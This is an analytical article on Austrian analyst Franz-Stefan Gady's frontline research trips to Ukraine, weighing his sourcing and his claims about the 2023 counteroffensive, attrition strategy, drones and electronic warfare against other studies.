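# Franz-Stefan Gady's frontline research trips to Ukraine and what they found

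## The visits and how the evidence was gathered

Franz-Stefan Gady is an Austrian military analyst, based in Vienna, who has repeatedly visited Ukrainian units near the front since Russia's full-scale invasion. He founded and runs Gady Consulting and has advised armed forces in Europe and the United States on structural reform and high-intensity war. According to The Diplomat's *Franz-Stefan Gady* page, he previously worked as a reporter, as a senior editor at that magazine and as a research fellow on future war at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. In April 2023 he joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as an adjunct senior fellow. CNAS (2023) by then described him as a former IISS fellow, but European Forum Alpbach's *Franz-Stefan Gady* entry for 2024 lists him as a consulting senior fellow at the IISS. CNAS's *Franz-Stefan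 Gady* biography says he has been embedded with the Afghan National Army, NATO forces and Kurdish militias as well as the Ukrainian Armed Forces. Berni (2025), in *Die Rückkehr des Krieges*, a review of Gady's 2024 book of the same name, retells the book's opening scene, a 2012 mortar attack in the Afghan mountains that was the first Gady lived through.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and failed to take Kyiv. That September, Ukraine liberated most of Kharkiv province. The eastern city of Bakhmut then became Moscow's main objective, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, and Russian forces captured the ruined city in the spring of 2023. In June 2023 Ukraine opened a counteroffensive, with its main effort in the south. The plan relied on manoeuvre, which means moving forces into position to break or bypass the enemy's defence, and on combined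 arms, which means using infantry, armour, artillery, engineers, air defence and drones together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. The Ukrainian brigades did not break through, and the fighting settled into attrition, in which each side tries to destroy the other's soldiers, equipment and ammunition faster than they can be replaced. Gady's reports bear most directly on the debate over whether the offensive failed because Ukraine had too few weapons or because of force employment, meaning how an army uses the soldiers and weapons it has.

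The front has moved slowly since. First-person view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, have joined artillery in creating a kill zone, the strip on both sides of the line where movement is extremely dangerous. Russian infantry tries to cross it by infiltration, sending very small groups through gaps in a thinly held line. By May 2026, Russian gains were approaching net zero, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Ukraine was challenging the static pattern, in part with mid-range strikes, which are drone attacks on supply routes, headquarters and air defences roughly 30 to 200 km behind the front. The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukrainian troops had been counterattacking in the south since February, and Kyiv claimed to have retaken more than 480 square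 kilometres.

### The trips

Field research here means visiting units, command posts and officials in a war zone to interview people and observe directly. Gady has often done this with three other analysts: Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and Konrad Muzyka, the Polish director of Rochan Consulting. Not all of them went on every trip, and published accounts do not always list who went.

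- October 2022. Kofman, Muzyka and Ryan Evans, the founder of the website War on the Rocks, covered more than 800 miles in about a week, through Kyiv, Odesa, Mykolaiv and newly liberated parts of Kherson Oblast. Kofman (2022), in *The Russia Contingency with Michael Kofman*, a podcast that the three recorded on the train out, thanks one more colleague without giving a name. Nothing there places Gady on the trip.
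- Late February 2023. Gady, Kofman, Lee and Muzyka went together. Muzyka called it "our second field trip" in Rochan Consulting's *Issue 276, 06 March* (2023), which leaves open whether Gady had been on the first. In Kyiv they met frontline soldiers, drone operators, unit commanders, the commander of a military branch, NGO staff and diplomats. Muzyka does not mention any other stop in Ukraine.
- July 2023. The same four visited Zaporizhzhia Oblast and the Donbas, the eastern region made up of Donetsk and Luhansk oblasts. Gady posted a 16-point thread on Twitter on 18 July and expanded on it the next day for The War Zone's *A Sobering Analysis Of Ukraine's Counteroffensive From The Front*.
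- Late 2023. A further trip preceded the essay on drones that Gady published in *Foreign Policy* that December.
- Early 2024. Gady spoke to the German press after another front visit and compared the mood with what he had found a year before. Magyar Nemzet's *Russia Ukraine war an insider sheds light on Ukrainian army's struggles* (2024) relayed the interview without naming a sector or any companions.
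- 2025 and 2026. Muzyka described trips in July and October 2025 in Rochan Consulting's *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025), and Kofman was freshly back from the front in August 2026, according to One Decision's *Russia-Ukraine War Ground Truth* (2026). Neither account names Gady. Doringer, in *Between Peace and the Front Lines*, interviewed him in 2026 and introduced him as someone who frequently travels to the front, without dating any of the journeys.

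Gady's own trips are well documented for 2023 but thinly documented after early 2024, though he very likely kept visiting Ukraine. His colleagues' reports from 2025 and 2026 are evidence of what they found, and it would be a mistake to credit those findings to Gady just because the four used to travel together.

### How the group worked

Gady told The War Zone that the four had "formed an informal research group" because visiting Ukraine gives insights "that you can't get from afar". In July 2023 they talked in the field to non-commissioned officers (the sergeants who lead small groups of soldiers), officers and brigade commanders, and afterwards to intelligence and defence officials in Kyiv. Because they went to the front first, they could compare the official account with what they had learned there.

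They also withheld some details. Gady declined to say where in Zaporizhzhia and the Donbas they had been, and Muzyka said in his notes on the February trip that he would not tie any statement to a particular person. Both are sensible precautions while the units are still fighting, but both make the evidence harder to assess. When Muzyka writes that soldiers increasingly disliked the battle for Bakhmut, or that President Zelensky was at odds with General Zaluzhny, then commander-in-chief, a reader cannot tell whether the source was a drone operator, a branch commander or a diplomat, even though these people would know very different things.

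James Sladden used a stricter design for the research he describes in *Field research in Ukraine*. He spent two weeks in late summer 2022 interviewing soldiers who had defended Kyiv that spring. Sladden, a former Royal Marine, gave each of them a consent declaration, let them tell the story their own way before asking questions, and walked the ground with some of them. His footnotes number the interviewees, so readers can see that several remarks about the terrain come from the same man, soldier no. 18. Because Sladden chose a finished battle and kept away from active combat, he could not learn how Ukrainian brigades were attacking that month.

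Gady's thread gives no count of interviews and no list of units. Another team listed the types of brigade it had visited (two air assault, one marine, one mechanised, one jaeger, plus assault units) in a February 2025 report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), but still described the result as field notes and "not an academic study".

Gady's wording in the thread indicates the basis for some of his claims. He reports seeing no systematic dismantling of the Russian defences "that I could observe", and he attributes the claim that the Russians were defending well to "Ukrainians we spoke to". He marks his view of the main cause of slow progress as his own inference with "IMO" (in my opinion). He gives no basis for other points, including that Ukraine had gained the upper hand in tube artillery and was running short of barrels. The artillery balance can't be observed from a single position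 at the front, so presumably somebody told him about it, but he doesn't identify the source in the thread.

### From thread to book

The thread's main advantage is speed, since Gady posted it while the offensive was still under way. An interview is a little slower but lets someone ask how he knows. In the thread, for instance, Gady wrote of "reduced impact" from HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launchers, because of Russian countermeasures. When The War Zone asked for more, he named two. Electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, navigation and radar signals, "apparently" had an effect, and air defence seemed to have shot some rockets down. He hedged both explanations appropriately, but a moment later he concluded much more firmly that the HIMARS effect of the previous summer was "definitely over".

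Interviews tend to push experts toward snappy, quotable sentences and forecasts. Rösli (2023), a retired Swiss general staff officer, complained of this in *Gedanken zu medientauglichen Militär-Experten*, writing about media coverage of the war in general. Longer conversations ease the pressure somewhat, and Gady has also done those, for instance on The Global Agora podcast after a front visit (*What is happening on the battlefield*).

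The risk of distortion grows each time an interview is relayed. Gady's early 2024 interview went from the German press to the news agency V4NA and then to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet. In the quoted passage, Gady says that the West shares responsibility for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. The newspaper interpreted this as a suggestion that Western troops could soon arrive to help, though he doesn't mention that in the passage.

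Essays and journal articles have space for argument and for evidence from elsewhere. Gady included both in *Foreign Policy* and, with Kofman, in two articles for *Survival*, the IISS journal. These formats also take longer to publish, and findings from this war become outdated. Muzyka's two trips in 2025 were about three months apart, and Rochan Consulting reported that Russian drone tactics had changed in between, with ordinary formations now striking Ukrainian units up to 10 km deep. The books are even less closely tied to any single visit. Berni describes *Die Rückkehr des Krieges* as a very personal and partly anecdotal appeal, and notes that Gady himself says it is not a scholarly treatise.

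After the October 2022 trip, Kofman discussed his impressions on the podcast, posted them as a thread on 3 November, and then let the website Russia Matters adapt the thread as *In the Thick of It*. All three draw on the same week in Ukraine, so they amount to one piece of evidence. The same applies to Gady's thread, his interviews and whatever he later wrote from the same notes.

### What a visit can show

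Some things are hard to learn without visiting the front. In autumn 2022 Muzyka, back from the Kherson area, told Kofman's listeners he could say "firsthand" that Russian artillery there could still return fire, contrary to claims on Twitter. Kofman saw how mud and broken roads slowed supply even in the rear. Sladden makes a similar case for seeing the terrain, because a gentle slope or low bank can decide a firefight but be nearly invisible on a screen. One soldier also took him to a village that had mattered to the defence of Kyiv but was missing from public accounts. Above all, commanders can explain why they chose one course over another. Footage of an assault can show a column halting, but not whether it was out of contact with its artillery or had never rehearsed with it.

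The group could estimate losses only roughly. In his March 2023 write-up of the February trip, Muzyka gave its estimate for the past month as between one and two Russians for each Ukrainian, perhaps more on some days and in some places. That range matters in a war of attrition, because it runs from equal losses to Russia losing twice as many people as Ukraine. Conditions also varied along the front, so a finding from one sector can't be applied to all of it. In the same write-up, Muzyka put the artillery ratio at one to five against Ukraine around Bakhmut and close to even near Vuhledar, also in Donetsk Oblast. A group that had visited only one of the two places would have come home with a wrong idea of the war, even if it honestly reported what it found.

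The trips gathered no firsthand evidence from the Russian side. Muzyka said on the train in 2022 that he would like to hear how Russian soldiers remembered the opening days, but that the group had no access to them. Gady's claims about Russian morale, ammunition or intentions therefore rest on Ukrainian accounts or on remote evidence that he could have used at home.

### Hosts, access and the guided picture

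Foreigners need the Ukrainian army's permission to reach the front, and it often refuses. Nieman Storyboard's *Embedded war reporting with courage and common sense* notes that the defence ministry and the armed forces seldom let journalists embed with frontline infantry. The delegation behind the American Foreign Policy Council's *AFPC Visits a Ukraine at War* (2023) saw only rear areas because its hosts would not expose visitors to the danger. In 2022 Kofman's group travelled in convoys with Ukrainian escorts, who said the visitors were probably the first foreigners in the newly liberated territory. Because the army can refuse access, visitors who want to return have a reason not to offend their hosts.

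Gady's findings make it hard to believe that the army simply showed him what it wanted him to see. In July 2023 Ukrainian officials were pointing to minefields as a key reason for the slow pace of the counteroffensive. Gady reported that soldiers and commanders at the front attributed it only partly to missing weapons. They more often blamed how forces were used, poor tactics, weak coordination between units, red tape, infighting and Soviet-style thinking, along with stiff Russian resistance. Muzyka's notes from the February trip had already covered Bakhmut and the quarrel at the top. In early 2024 Gady spoke of "a sense of aimlessness" among the troops.

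The people Gady met may still have skewed the evidence, because they had interests of their own, separate from the government's. An officer whose attack has failed, for example, may prefer to blame headquarters. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, by another regular visitor to Ukraine, warns that much of the data analysts use comes from drone units "constantly on the hunt for resources". Personal networks also affect who gets interviewed. Some of the contacts Kofman and Muzyka met in 2022 were people they had known for months over encrypted messaging apps. These contacts made the two less dependent on the ministry's choice of interviewees, but tilted their sample towards people who like talking to foreign analysts.

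Travelling as a group does not solve this problem. When Gady, Kofman, Lee and Muzyka agree about July 2023, they are drawing largely on the same conversations. It can also be hard to tell whose view is whose. The War Zone introduced the thread as the group's insights and, a few lines later, as Gady's takeaways. Four specialists can catch one another's misunderstandings, but they still have no first-hand evidence from brigades that none of them visited. The brigades that receive foreign analysts are probably not the worst ones. Gady wrote in July 2023 that the quality of the Ukrainian officers and sergeants "we met" appeared excellent, so his assessment does not cover units the group did not meet.

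## Artillery, attrition and the 2023 counteroffensive

Before the counteroffensive began, Gady and Kofman (2023) argued in *Ukraine's Strategy of Attrition*, in the spring issue of *Survival*, that Ukraine wins ground by first wearing the enemy down, mainly with artillery, and then exploiting the damage with manoeuvre. They judged that in 2022 manoeuvre had worked only where long attrition had made it easy.

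Gady and Kofman drew on two offensives. In Kharkiv province, Ukraine took back more than 6,000 square kilometres in under ten days. Many analysts credited HIMARS rockets, which had reportedly hit more than 400 targets over the previous three months. Gady and Kofman thought Russia's shortage of soldiers there mattered more. Some units were at a quarter of their strength, better units had moved south, and almost no reserves remained to close a gap. In Kherson, the Russians had dense, layered defences. Rockets had reduced their supply route over the Dnipro to one bridge and some ferries, but Ukraine's first push still stalled with significant casualties. Eventually, 30,000 to 40,000 Russian troops withdrew in good order.

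The comparison is persuasive about rockets, because months of strikes on Kherson's supply lines did not make the defence there collapse. It is less persuasive about attrition, in which Gady and Kofman include desertion, exhaustion and refusals to fight as well as combat losses. They acknowledge that Russia had too few soldiers for such a long front in any case, and that shortage may explain the outcome at Kharkiv equally well. By spring 2023 Russia had mobilised about 300,000 people and the front was no longer thinly held, so they expected the next offensive to look more like Kherson.

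They thought Ukraine was unlikely to escape attrition, even with better training and more precision weapons. Training in combined arms could give Ukraine an edge in quality, they wrote, and NATO countries should expand it. But the first American course in Germany had trained only about 635 soldiers over five weeks, and by then both armies were fighting mostly in companies rather than brigades. About a third of Ukraine's 350 Western-supplied guns were out of action at any given time.

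That forecast held up well. It also means Gady went to the front in July with expectations, which the soldiers he met largely confirmed.

### The July findings as a causal argument

In his July thread, reproduced by The War Zone, Gady reported that Ukraine was short of enablers, the supporting equipment that lets armoured units advance, such as demining gear and air defence. Commanders therefore seldom used mechanised formations. Squads, platoons and companies of infantry did most of the fighting, with artillery support, and measured their progress in metres. Brigades also struggled to coordinate on a large scale, so operations were, in Gady's words, "more sequential than synchronized". The artillery fired and then the infantry went in, which left the infantry exposed to Russian missiles and shells. Ukraine fell back on attrition "by default", hoping to weaken the defences until manoeuvre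 became possible.

Gady considered the lack of coordination the main cause of slow progress. He wrote that minefields slowed and channelled the attackers, but that the inability to run complex combined arms operations at scale was "much more impactful". His most specific evidence was that Russian anti-tank guided missiles had stopped some assaults before they reached the first minefield, so more demining vehicles could not have saved them. Gady doesn't say how many assaults were stopped this way, and mines may still have mattered a lot to the units that got further.

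He also reported that Ukraine had gained superiority in tube artillery, meaning guns and howitzers, while Russia kept it in multiple rocket launchers in the south. The claim about tube artillery seems inconsistent with figures from the Ukrainian General Staff. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2024), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, uses these figures to describe the main line of attack, which ran south from Orikhiv towards Tokmak. Ukraine never had more than 55 guns of 155-mm calibre firing there at once. At best each had about 70 rounds a day, or some 3,850 in all, and Ukrainian guns sometimes had as few as 10 rounds each. Russia could draw on more than 720 artillery systems and up to 230 rocket launchers to defend the sector.

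Ukraine's advantage was in range and detection. *Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), an earlier RUSI study of the offensive's opening weeks, describes crews of American-made M777 howitzers who normally had to move within 2 to 15 minutes of opening fire. This time they drove the Russian guns back and could keep firing with little need to move. The advantage shrank as the infantry advanced, because Ukrainian guns could not safely follow through narrow, mined lanes while Russian attack drones targeted them. Gady's claim of superiority is therefore plausible for July, if it refers to certain places and certain distances.

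Maintaining even that advantage wore out the guns. Watling and Reynolds explain that the barrel shortage Gady reported was hard to fix because Ukraine was operating 17 different artillery systems and NATO countries had too few machines for making barrels. Ammunition was also limited. Gady argued that cluster munitions, shells that scatter many small bomblets, would let Ukraine keep up its rate of fire into the autumn. In *Perseverance and Adaptation*, Kofman and Lee (2023) called them nasty weapons with lingering effects but saw no other way to meet the demand. Watling and colleagues later found that the cluster shells had let Ukraine fire more rounds each day and had made its fire more lethal.

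Attrition let Ukraine advance slowly, but only while it had enough shells. In the spring, Gady and Kofman had estimated that Ukraine needed about 90,000 a month. RUSI's *Ukraine Must Prepare for a Hard Winter* puts consumption during the offensive at more than 200,000 rounds a month, a rate that NATO's stocks and factories could not sustain.

### Three hours between the barrage and the assault

The opening attack near Orikhiv, on the night of 3 to 4 June, shows why sequence matters. A barrage before an assault is mostly meant to suppress the defenders by keeping them in their shelters and away from their weapons. It kills only some of them, and the rest can return to their posts when the shelling stops.

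Armoured vehicles moving at 10 km an hour take six minutes to cover the last kilometre. If the guns stop when the vehicles set off, the defenders have all six minutes to get back to their missile launchers, but if the guns keep firing until the vehicles are 300 metres away, they have a little under two. Those speeds and distances are illustrative, but Watling and colleagues put the actual gap between the shelling and the attack that night at about three hours. Attacking units had run into Ukrainian obstacles and exchanged fire with the Ukrainians already holding the line. By the time they attacked, the Russians had had plenty of time to recover, and the sun was up. Kofman and Lee describe a unit arriving a couple of hours late, and note that the attackers lost the benefit of their Western vehicles' night-vision equipment as a result.

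Poor coordination and minefields made each other's effects worse. Companies drove into narrow lanes that engineers had blasted through the minefields. When Russian fire or a mine disabled the lead vehicle, the vehicles behind had no room to turn. Drivers who tried to go around the disabled vehicle hit mines, and Russian artillery shelled the stationary column.

The three-hour delay was an accident, but Gady was describing a broader habit. Kofman and Lee say that Ukrainian forces prefer to make artillery the decisive element and send troops in afterwards. Closing the gap between the barrage and the assault takes rehearsal and soldiers who will advance close behind their own shellfire. According to Watling and colleagues, troops who had trained too little with artillery were unwilling to do so.

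### Novodarivka and Rivnopil

Watling and Reynolds come close to comparing good and bad coordination. They reconstructed the fighting for two neighbouring villages from participants' accounts, captured documents, satellite images and unpublished video.

At Novodarivka on 4 June, engineers blew two six-metre-wide lanes through the mines. In the first, armoured trucks sank into ground that the tanks ahead had churned up, and two Russian tanks picked off the column from around 800 metres. In the second, the company sped up to escape two more tanks, strayed off the lane and lost every vehicle to mines. Some infantry reached the village on foot and held on, but the attackers lost two companies' worth of equipment.

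The attack on the Russian position outside Rivnopil went very differently, even though lightly equipped Territorial Defence troops led it. They had two borrowed tanks and one battery of artillery. The tanks fired from the front, and smoke shells made it look as if infantry was advancing behind them. A second group opened fire from the tree line to the east. When the Russians shifted to meet it, a platoon that had crept up on the western side rushed the thinned-out trenches. Ukrainian losses were light.

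The force with less equipment and better timing did better, which supports Gady. The comparison is imperfect, because the Rivnopil attackers went in on foot and their commanders had just seen what happened at Novodarivka. Even with good coordination, the advance was slow. Watling and Reynolds put the pace of such deliberate attacks at roughly 700 to 1,200 metres every five days. The Russian defences south of Orikhiv were about 30 km deep, so crossing them at that pace would have taken four to seven months.

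Platoons that coordinated well could therefore save lives and vehicles without producing a breakthrough. Gady's diagnosis concerned coordination "at scale", which required people and equipment that Ukraine lacked. Trained staff officers were scarce, and a typical battalion could produce only about two platoons fully capable of leading an assault. After Rivnopil, the units had to pause partly because they had just one vehicle that could cross the next obstacle.

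### Was force employment the main cause?

The Ukrainian officials who blamed the minefields had good reason. Russian doctrine called for fields 120 metres deep, but after the first clashes Russian units aimed for 500 metres, far more than Ukraine's explosive line charges could clear quickly. They also stacked anti-tank mines to destroy the rollers on breaching vehicles. The corps that opened the attack had ten demining vehicles, which overheated and shut down if they ploughed for long. Watling and colleagues report that Ukraine's partners made their main pledges of equipment only in January 2023, after months of discussion, and that a batch of American demining vehicles delivered in August was not ready for use until October.

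Training is harder to assign to one side of the dispute. In July 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the allies had trained 17 brigades, or 63,000 troops, in combined arms. Gady told The War Zone that compressed timelines were one reason those troops struggled with such operations. Watling and colleagues describe five weeks of basic training in Britain, followed by perhaps a month of training as units. They think the whole process needs about eight months. Some brigades had up to five kinds of armoured vehicle, often in different versions from the ones their crews had trained on. When such a brigade botches an attack, the immediate cause is force employment, but Western governments also contributed by putting off a decision the previous autumn.

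Kyiv itself chose to give the main attack to newly formed units and keep many of its experienced ones around Bakhmut. Kofman and Lee think veterans with the new equipment might have avoided many of the early mistakes. They agree with Gady that Ukraine struggled to coordinate attacks by a battalion or more, but both were on the July trip, so their agreement adds little independent support. Their emphasis differs somewhat from his, as they think attrition suited Ukraine's strengths and that sending whole brigades forward would probably have caused more confusion and greater losses. They were too hopeful in early September, when they wrote that the offensive was gaining momentum. In *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, Kofman (2024) judged that it had run out of strength by the end of that month.

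Watling and colleagues think the deepest problem was that the plan did not match the available forces. The original plan was for 12 brigades to isolate Tokmak within seven days, fast enough to face only six Russian regiments. When it became clear that the brigades were not ready, planners hoped instead that the shock of the attack would break Russian morale. It didn't, and the slow advance let Russia use all of its 105,000 troops in the sector. The three authors worked with the Ukrainian General Staff and say their study is not impartial. One would expect them to stress late Western deliveries, which makes their criticism of Ukrainian planning more telling.

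They nonetheless call the original concept sound. A later commentary in War on the Rocks rejects that view and blames an American "maneuver bias" for sending Ukraine head-on against fortified lines with no open flank. Kofman says the concept may have made sense in theory but no longer did by May 2023.

Gady wrote that most NATO-style militaries would struggle with such operations even more than the Ukrainians did, a qualification that critics of Ukraine tend to leave out. He told The War Zone that among Western armies only the American one could attempt them at scale, and that even it would find these defences very difficult. If he is right, Ukraine's failure to master combined arms was due more to the demands of the plan than to Ukrainian shortcomings.

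The interviews, the battlefield reconstruction and the staff data all show that new brigades had too little training, that their first company-sized attacks failed, and that the attackers could not handle the mines. There is also decent evidence that equipment alone was not enough. The 47th Mechanized Brigade, arguably the best equipped of the new units, failed at first and did better after it adapted. Experienced brigades without new Western equipment made progress around Bakhmut, although the Russians had had less time to prepare defences there.

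Gady was right, then, to reject the explanation that Ukraine simply lacked weapons, but his ranking of the causes is much harder to establish. An army can't carry out combined-arms attacks without the necessary equipment, and his own account begins with a shortage of enablers. Nobody could compare a brigade with ample demining equipment but poor coordination against one with little equipment but good coordination, attacking the same trenches, so calling force employment the "main" cause remains a judgement.

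### Defence first, then a new advantage

By early 2024, Ukraine had a tired army and too few shells. In *Making Attrition Work*, their second article for *Survival*, Gady and Kofman (2024) proposed that Ukraine rebuild its advantage, starting with an effective defence in depth that would reduce its losses and its need for ammunition. According to the publisher's summary of *Survival 66.1* (2024), they also warned against applying a manoeuvre-centred Western approach to the war.

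Defence in depth means preparing several lines, one behind another, and accepting that the first may fall. Fewer soldiers have to sit in the most exposed trenches, and the defenders can give up a position without having to retake it. Fortifications also reduce the number of shells the defenders need. According to a parallel proposal in War on the Rocks, stronger defences along the front of nearly 1,000 km would also let Ukraine rotate its troops and free its best units.

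Russia's conduct in 2023 gives this reasoning some support. The Russians had built defences in depth south of Orikhiv, but they chose to fight in front of their main lines and to counterattack for lost ground. Kofman found that this stopped the Ukrainians from gaining momentum but led to much higher Russian losses. Ukraine had fewer people to spare, so it had more reason to give up ground to save lives, though doing so is politically painful. It had held on in Bakhmut after this stopped making military sense, partly because its government feared that a withdrawal would slow the delivery of Western weapons.

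The 2024 strategy was still attrition, but the emphasis had moved from using up Russian strength to conserving Ukraine's, and any return to the offensive would have to wait.

### Whom attrition favours in 2026

In *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia*, a July 2026 RAND commentary, Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin argue that Ukraine is now winning through attrition. Many analysts had long assumed that a war of attrition would favour Russia, which has more than three times as many people. Gentile and Radin cite a war plan that aims for 200 Russian soldiers killed for each square kilometre Russia takes and at least 50,000 "eliminated" each month. Ukrainian drone units earn points for filmed kills and exchange them for more drones, while long-range strikes on oil and gas sites reduce the money Russia has for the war.

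The two authors put Russian deaths at more than 300 a day, or a little over 9,000 a month, so the target of 50,000 is attainable only if it includes the wounded. They say Ukraine can reach that target but don't claim that it regularly does. They also concede that such losses have so far produced little effective opposition inside Russia.

Gady and Kofman's 2023 article treated attrition as a way to make an advance possible, while Gentile and Radin argue that it could end the war directly by breaking Russia's will to fight. Gentile and Radin's precedent is the German collapse of 1918. That example supports Gady and Kofman's view at least as well, since Allied armies had been driving the Germans back for three months before the armistice.

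Daily Friend's *Ukraine a theory of victory* (2026), an August article on a South African website, is more doubtful. It reports that units in the Zaporizhzhia region describe advances of less than 100 metres a week, and that Russia still has the advantage by the traditional measure of people and conventional equipment. It adds that land is very hard to win back without manoeuvre forces. In September, the Ukrainian analyst Mykola Bielieskov (2026) objected in *Ukraine has changed the math of the war* that better numbers alone will not bring victory.

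The two sides of the debate disagree more about what would count as winning than about the casualties. If Ukraine only needs to make Russia stop, a favourable rate of losses might be enough, although nobody knows at what point Moscow would give in. To recover territory, Ukraine would also need a stretch of front as thinly held as Kharkiv was in September 2022, and brigades ready to break through it. Watling and colleagues estimate that those brigades would have to start training about eight months in advance.

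## Drones, electronic warfare and the transparent battlefield

A brigade preparing a breakthrough has to gather its vehicles near the front before the enemy can find and destroy them. By the autumn of 2023, many soldiers and analysts doubted that this was still possible. They held the transparent-battlefield thesis, which says that constant surveillance makes it almost impossible to hide or mass troops.

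Major General Vadym Skibitsky, deputy commander of Ukraine's military intelligence service, is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The new warfare?* (2023) as saying that an army could now discover an advancing column in three to five minutes and hit it in another three. He said troops on the move would survive ten minutes at most. At an illustrative speed of 20 km an hour, a column covers 2 to 2.7 km in the six to eight minutes before the first strike. In Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* (2026), a drone officer puts the kill zone of 2023 and 2024 at 3 to 5 km, so the column would still be inside it.

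The drones were cheap. In *Drones Everywhere*, Trofimov (2023) describes watching a Ukrainian pilot near Bakhmut blow up a truck full of Russian troops with an FPV drone that cost about $300 to assemble. The pilot said Russian traffic had been heavy enough to cause jams in the city before his unit began flying there.

General Zaluzhny gave the best-known version of the thesis that November. He told *The Economist*, as Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported, that during a day at the front the screens showed 140 Russian vehicles burning, all destroyed within four hours of coming into artillery range. He concluded that each side saw everything the other did, and that only something as new as gunpowder once was would break the deadlock. The Spokesman-Review's *Ukraine’s top commander says war has hit a ‘stalemate’* places his visit at Avdiivka, an eastern town that Russia had begun attacking in October.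 The Russians had sent columns from four brigades behind mine-clearing vehicles, much as Ukraine had in June, and like Ukraine they then switched to attacking on foot. Both armies failed in the same way, so a common cause seems likely, though both had also driven heavy columns at prepared defences.

### Gady's reply

Gady answered in *Foreign Policy* on 6 December 2023. In the excerpt in CNAS's *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine* (2023), he first gave more ordinary reasons for the failed counteroffensive, such as strong defences and poor coordination. He accepted that surveillance had changed the fighting, but in a passage preserved on the annotation website Hypothesis (2023), he wrote that it had "significantly shrunk the window of opportunity" for larger attacks without closing it entirely.

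Skibitsky's minutes cover two steps, finding a target and hitting it. Most of the gaps that Gady described slow down the finding.

Darkness is the simplest limit on drones. Ordinary drone cameras need light, and drones with infrared cameras, which detect heat, cost more. Both armies used infrared drones widely but had far fewer of them than ordinary ones, which left stretches of the front without drone coverage at night. Gady wrote that most Ukrainian attacks therefore took place before dawn or late in the evening. No visitor could have watched most of those attacks, so he must have relied on what Ukrainians told the group.

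Weather has a similar effect. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for Dec. 6-8, 2023* (2023), a war bulletin that summarised the essay in detail, explains that cloud, strong wind and rain keep many drones on the ground. Artillery then also fires less, because its crews have fewer targets and no drones overhead to correct their aim. In dense fog, drones may pose no threat.

Terrain affects both how soldiers hide and how drones fly. Soldiers can go underground, and a ridge can block the radio link between a pilot and a drone, especially when the drone dives. The Conflict Intelligence Team points out that a drone launched from high ground can fly further, while crews on low ground usually need a second drone in the air to relay the signal. For this reason, many analysts had wanted Ukraine to withdraw from low-lying Bakhmut to the nearby heights.

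Jammers interfere with the second step, the strike. Both armies were fitting small jammers to vehicles and placing them beside trenches. These could make an approaching FPV drone veer off and crash. A small jammer can do this because radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance. If the pilot is 5 km from the drone and the jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer is 50 times closer, and at equal power its signal arrives about 2,500 times stronger.

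### An assault at dawn

The attack Gady described in the essay was small. According to the Conflict Intelligence Team, an assault group had about 10 to 16 soldiers. Two or three armoured carriers dropped them directly into the Russian trenches while two or more tanks supported them. If the soldiers took the position at dawn, they had to hold it against counterattacks until night, when they could move again or receive reinforcements.

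The timing lets the carriers approach while most drone cameras pick up very little, and gives the soldiers some light for the fighting inside the trench. But an hour later there is enough light for the Russian drones too, and the group is on its own for the rest of the day. Southern Ukraine gets about eight and a half hours of daylight in December and 16 in June, so a group that attacks in midsummer has to make its ammunition last nearly twice as long. If four of 12 soldiers are wounded in the first hour, the other eight have to hold the trench until dark.

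This shows how a platoon can take a trench despite surveillance, but Gady's claim was about larger attacks, for which the essay's case is weaker. Five such assaults side by side would need 10 to 15 carriers and at least ten tanks, all moving up to the same few kilometres of front in the same few hours of darkness. The few infrared drones on that sector would have far more to find, and finding any part of the force might give away the rest. Gady thought that small successes could "set the conditions" for larger assaults later, and he called it premature to declare those a thing of the past. He was inferring this from small attacks and had no large one to cite as evidence.

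### Jamming, HIMARS and the cable

Jamming had already hurt Ukraine that summer. The HIMARS rockets whose decline Gady reported in July steer partly by GPS, and the satellite signal is so faint when it reaches the ground that a jammer near the target can overpower it. The rocket must then rely on its own motion sensors, whose small errors add up over the flight and can cause a near miss that may leave a bridge or headquarters standing.

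Zaluzhny supported the point in November, saying that Western weapons had lost effectiveness because of their GPS navigation, The Spokesman-Review reported. He had access to strike results that Gady did not, but their accounts may not be fully independent because Gady's group had talked to defence and intelligence officials in Kyiv.

In his interview with The War Zone, Gady drew a general lesson for the other long-range precision weapons that the West was supplying: "Russia, sooner or later, will find a countermeasure to it." That prediction is hard to get wrong because it has no deadline. How long Russia takes matters more to an army than whether it eventually succeeds. HIMARS reached Ukraine in June 2022, so on Gady's account it was most effective for about a year, long enough to help in two offensives.

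Fibre-optic drones soon countered the trench jammers in his essay. They unreel a thin glass cable as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam. Muzyka reported for Rochan Consulting that regular Russian units were flying versions with extended range by October 2025. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, found that fibre-optic drones had grown from about a fifth to 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. The title of Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* is the verdict of a Ukrainian electronic-warfare commander.

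Ukrainians quoted in GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* complained that the cable's fibre windings can dampen the explosive's fragmentation, and added that the Russians would simply send ten more drones. Jammers still work against drones that use radio, and the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. Even so, this is the most outdated of the gaps that Gady listed.

Darkness was becoming less safe too. In the week of the essay, the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko warned that Russia had more and more drones with night vision and thermal cameras, the Conflict Intelligence Team noted.

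### Rubicon and the wider kill zone

The field evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from Muzyka and Lee. It can be used to check the claims in Gady's 2023 essay, but it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind since. His 2024 article with Kofman, which put defence first, is compatible with the essay, since an army short of shells could do little with a narrow window of opportunity anyway.

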